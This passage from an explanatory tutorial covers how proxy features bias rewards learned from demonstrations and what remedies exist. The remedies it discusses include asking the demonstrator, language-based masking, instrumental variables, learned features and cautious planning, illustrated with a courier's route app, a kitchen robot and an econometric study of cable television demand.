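The successful model describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop to the left therefore has the same effect on the model's inputs as moving the hand to the right. The researchers specified the object types by hand and included "laptop", the right concept, from the start. They also produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the arm and editing the scene.

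When the true feature is not on the list, varied data can only remove the proxy weight. An app with a park weight of 0 scores the routes equally and chooses at random, which gives an average regret of 1.0 in any district. Removing the proxy therefore raises regret from 0.20 to 1.0 in the original district, but lowers it from 1.60 to 1.0 where the park was quieter on only 20% of trips.

Varying the situations can also attenuate the weights on other listed features, because it leaves more of the courier's behaviour unexplained.

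### Asking the demonstrator

An engineer can also ask the person what she cares about. The robot of Merker and colleagues chooses its questions by measuring how much each listed feature varies across her demonstrations, since a feature she controls carefully should vary little. The researchers simulated demonstrators who cared about different subsets of the features to find out how much variation to expect. The robot finds the subset of neglected features that best explains the variation it observes and requests new demonstrations of those features. When it fits the weights, the old demonstrations have little influence on those features, and the new ones have little influence on the rest.

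Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or received no guidance. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale from the worst to the best available.

| Guidance before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
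|---|---|
| The robot names the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| The robot shows its current plan | −0.016 |
| None | −0.018 |

The gain came largely from the way the fit treated the two sets of demonstrations. When it treated them alike, naming the feature gave −0.017, about the same as no guidance. When the researchers had the fit treat the sets differently in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the robot can justify treating the sets differently only after it has named a feature, because otherwise it has no information about what the person was attending to. The robot always named the right feature, and participants had heard all four goals of the task beforehand. The study therefore measured how much a correct question helps, but did not test whether the robot would find one.

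Five participants preferred having the neglected feature named, five preferred watching the plan, and two preferred no guidance. People who watched the plan often misidentified the neglected feature. Watching may still be better when a feature is missing from the reward, because a person can notice a cup passing too close to her elbow even if the robot cannot name the problem.

A proxy can pass the variance check. If the person sits at the laptop and keeps the cup at a steady distance from her body, the cup's distance from the laptop is steady too. The robot would conclude that she had taught it the laptop feature well and would not ask about it.

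Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use spoken or written instructions instead. Their robot's state is 19 numbers giving the position and orientation of its hand, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which numbers matter. During training, the method changes the unmarked numbers at random and penalises any resulting change in the reward. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path and proposes possible meanings, which included the right one 76.4% of the time.

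On average, a version that received the instructions but did not use the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a real robot arm, the marks reduced regret by 44.8%. The penalty worked better than deleting the unmarked numbers, because the language model sometimes fails to mark a number that matters, and the learner cannot recover a number once it is deleted.

For a proxy weight, this tells the learner that the weight should be about zero. If the person in the kitchen says "Keep the cup away from me", the penalty discourages any weight on the laptop, even if she never left her chair during the demonstrations. The learner can then put the weight on her position, which is one of the 19 numbers. If her position were not one of them, the penalty would remove the proxy without replacing it, as with the courier's park weight of zero.

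Both methods thus assume that the true feature is available. Without it, the engineer could still ask the courier why she took the street route last Friday, and she might mention the noise from the school.

### Correcting a weight without observing the missing feature

Economists often need to know how buyers respond to price, although they can never measure everything buyers like about a product. Their usual solution is an instrument, a recorded variable that must meet three conditions, according to Shao and colleagues. It must be unrelated to the missing feature, it must shift the listed feature (here, price), and it must affect the outcome only through the listed feature.

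Petrin and Train (2009) applied the idea to television in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*. Their data covered 11,810 American households in 172 local markets, each with one cable company. A household could choose an aerial, basic cable, cable with premium channels, or a satellite dish. The data included prices and the number of channels, but not the quality of the programmes. Companies with better programmes can charge more, so quality is an omitted feature that rises with price. For each cable package, the instrument was the average price that the same company charged in its other markets. They reasoned that a company's costs are similar everywhere, so its prices elsewhere reflect those costs and not the quality of the local service.

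The correction uses the residual from the previous section's test for a missing feature, which is a package's actual price minus the price predicted from its recorded attributes and the instrument. The researchers refitted the choice model with the residual as an extra feature, called a control function, beside the price. Because the instrument is unrelated to programme quality, whatever quality adds to the price ends up in the residual. The residual's weight therefore absorbs the preference for quality, and the weight on price depends on the remaining price differences, which come from costs.

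In an earlier version of the study, Petrin and Train (2003), in *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models*, reported coefficients that give these weights on a dollar of monthly price:

| Income group | Without the residual | With the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.020 | −0.097 |
| 2 | −0.005 | −0.082 |
| 3 | +0.004 | −0.072 |
| 4 | +0.007 | −0.070 |
| 5 (highest) | +0.011 | −0.066 |

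Without the correction, the top three groups, which included most households, seemed to like paying more, and the model predicted that total demand would rise with price. With the correction, every group disliked higher prices, and richer households disliked them less. The weight on the number of cable channels also changed from negative to positive. The residuals had positive weights, as they should if they stand in for good programmes.

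The correction made the estimates less precise. The standard error of the first group's price weight rose from 0.0047 to 0.0400, because the corrected model uses only part of the variation in price. Petrin and Train point out that the uncorrected model's small standard error was misleading, as it was for the courier.

No calculation can fully verify an instrument. If a cable company advertises nationally, demand and prices may rise in all its markets together, and its prices in other markets then partly reflect the missing influence. Petrin and Train tried replacing those prices with the average characteristics of each market's households. The estimated response to price became stronger, as one would expect if the original instrument was slightly contaminated. A second method, which gives every product in every market its own constant, produced a price weight of −0.092 for the first group,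 close to the −0.097 above. That method used the same instrument as the original estimate, so the agreement is better evidence for the calculation than for the instrument.

### An instrument for demonstrations

An engineer who controls the demonstrations can create an instrument by randomising part of the layout. Suppose the courier dislikes longer routes (−1 per kilometre) and likes quiet ones (+2), but the feature list contains only length. Of her two routes, the quieter one is always a kilometre longer. Its reward is higher by −1 + 2 = 1, so she takes it 73% of the time, and the learned weight on length is +1.

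Now the engineer tosses a coin before each trip to decide which of two doors she delivers to. One door adds a further kilometre to the quiet route, and the other adds a kilometre to the noisy route. The extra kilometre doesn't change which route is quieter, and she doesn't care which door she uses.

| Coin lengthens | Extra length of the quiet route | True advantage of the quiet route | Share of trips on it |
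|---|---|---|---|
| the quiet route | 2 km | −2 + 2 = 0 | 50% |
| the noisy route | 0 km | 0 + 2 = 2 | 88.1% |

Adding the coin without any correction changes the learned weight from +1 to 0, because the trips with equally long routes carry no information about length and she splits evenly on the others. The control function removes the rest of the proxy weight. Regressing each route's length on whether the coin lengthened it leaves a residual that is one kilometre higher for the quiet route. Including this residual in the model gives length its true weight of −1 and the residual a weight of 2. The last column gives the same weight on length, since two extra kilometres lower the log odds of the quiet route from 2 to 0, or −1 per kilometre.

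The coin toss has to change the length enough to give a precise estimate. With 400 trips, the standard error of the corrected weight is about 0.13. If the doors changed the length by only 100 metres, the standard error would be about 1.1, too large for the estimate to be useful. The correction would also fail if one door were on a noisy road, because the coin toss would then change quiet as well as length.

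In the kitchen, the engineer could toss a coin to decide where to put the laptop. If the laptop's position depends only on the coin, the distances to the laptop and the person are unrelated, and an ordinary fit is enough. If the person then pulls the laptop towards her chair, its final position depends partly on where she sits, and the engineer needs the two-step correction with the coin as the instrument.

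Even with a perfectly corrected weight, the reward still leaves out quiet. With the corrected weight of −1, the app always picks the shorter route. In the original district, without the coin, its regret is 1 on every trip, while the app with the uncorrected weight of +1 had no regret because it always picked the quiet route. In a district where the two routes are equally noisy and one is a kilometre longer, the corrected app has no regret and the uncorrected one has a regret of 1. An engineer could keep the residual and its weight of 2 in the reward, but the residual is also a proxy for quiet and would fail in the second district.

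Even without randomisation, the log may contain an instrument. Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of each trajectory as one. Their method removes the effect of noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner could see, such as wind, provided that its influence dies out after a known number of steps. The longer the influence lasts, the weaker the instrument becomes. The method can't recover information that the demonstrator had but the log lacks, and a missing reward feature is usually of this kind. In their example of an airline that sets ticket prices, staff know about seasonal events that the data omit, and the best a learner can do is infer those events from recent history. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, test candidate variables to find a valid instrument before they learn a policy.

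### Adding the missing feature

If the engineer can name the missing feature and measure it where the machine will work, adding it to the list is the only remedy here that lets the reward represent the preference. But the demonstrations may not separate the new feature from its proxy, so the engineer also needs varied situations. With 400 trips at ρ = 0.9, the standard error of the park weight is 0.26. Another 320 ordinary trips would reduce it to about 0.19, and 320 trips on sports days would reduce it to about 0.12. Before "quiet" was on the list, the extra trips only removed the proxy, but now they also improve the app.

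Some features are easy to recognise but hard to program. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents FERL, a method that lets people teach such features directly. The person guides the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. The feature should fall steadily along this path, so every pair of points on it gives a comparison. A path of 20 points gives 190 comparisons. A neural network learns a function that fits them, and the robot adds this function to its list of features and refits the weights.

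In a user study with a simulated arm, non-experts taught the robot useful features. When they had to teach every feature from scratch, the benefit for the final reward was less clear. The network can learn only from what the robot records. If the robot's state doesn't include a person's position, more guiding won't teach the network to keep away from her, although it may learn where she usually sits.

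The same limit applies to the choice model of Sifringer and colleagues, which adds a neural network to a short list of hand-picked features. The network learns from other recorded variables, which the researchers keep separate so that the weights on the hand-picked features stay interpretable. It can capture a missing preference that is reflected in those variables, but it couldn't capture the courier's preference for quiet unless one of them, such as the school's calendar, was correlated with the noise.

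### Limiting where the reward applies

If the engineer can neither add the feature nor find an instrument, the fitted reward may still be good enough for situations like those in the demonstrations. The courier's app, for example, does slightly better than she does in its original district. Benac and colleagues are similarly cautious about medical records. They suggest collecting better data or treating later analyses carefully when experts' decisions make sense only with a lot of unrecorded information.

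Comparing the planner's behaviour with the demonstrations would catch endless laps of the park, but not a move to a district with noisy parks, because the "park" feature takes the same two values there. The limit therefore has to cover whatever keeps the correlation stable. For the courier, that means the district, the school year and the courier herself. In the kitchen, it includes where the person sits and where she leaves the laptop.

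### Planning with several possible rewards

A planner can also take into account that the weights may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a designer has written by hand. They treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, since it only had to produce good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If w̃ is the written weight vector and w* the true one, their model is

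P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Any two true rewards that value this behaviour equally, relative to the alternatives, remain equally plausible. In one approximation, the robot pretends that it has seen β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃ and runs maximum entropy IRL. With real demonstrations, an engineer can skip the pretence and use the posterior of a Bayesian IRL learner.

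Uncertainty about the weights does not affect a planner that maximises average reward, because the average over many weight vectors equals the reward under their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weight vectors from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the least favourable one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a grid in which one tile has an unknown reward and lies on the shortest way to the goal. By average reward, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round it 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, crossing is worth only 2.7, and the planner goes round.

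*Inverse Reward Design* includes a test with a proxy, in which a robot in a grid world has two sensors that both report the type of terrain and always agree in training. In the test, some cells contain lava, which looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for these cells. The robot that plans for the least favourable weights goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

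The courier's app could do the same if "quiet" were on its list and it had noise readings. Suppose all her demonstrations come from days when the park was quieter, and the weights (park, quiet) could be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). A noisy park might be worth nothing, if the weights are (0, 2), and so might a quiet street, if they are (2, 0). A quiet park is worth 2 under all three, so the app should send her there if it can.

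This kind of planning doesn't help if "quiet" isn't on the list. After 400 trips, every plausible park weight is positive, so even the most cautious planner sends her through the park on sports days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They got good results without a feature for lava, but each cell came with 50 raw measurements that differed for lava, so some weighting of those measurements could still penalise it.

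One drawback of cautious planning is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things. Another is that its choices depend on which outcome counts as zero, because the worst case is measured against that reference point. The average feature counts from training worked best of the reference points the researchers compared. With that choice, a robot that is unsure of its reward tends to behave as it did in training, which also limits where the reward applies.

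### Which remedy to use

| Situation | Remedy | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The missing feature has a name, and the machine can measure it | Add it and collect demonstrations in which it and its proxy differ | Any other missing features |
| Both features are on the list, but the demonstrations don't separate them | Vary the layout, let the person edit the scene, or ask her | Little, if the new data separate them well |
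| The machine can't measure the missing feature, but a stable cause links it to a proxy (a tilted cup spills coffee) | Keep the proxy weight | The weight doesn't describe her preferences |
| The machine can't measure it, and the engineer wants to know her true weight on a listed feature | Randomise part of the layout, or find an instrument | The reward still ignores the missing feature |
| There is no instrument, and the machine will work where the demonstrations took place | Use the fitted reward there only | A change in the correlation may go unnoticed |
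| The machine will work elsewhere, and several listed features could explain the demonstrations | Plan for the least favourable weights | The machine avoids good novelties too |
| The machine will work elsewhere, and nobody can name or measure the missing feature | Leave the decision to a person | The machine saves her no effort |
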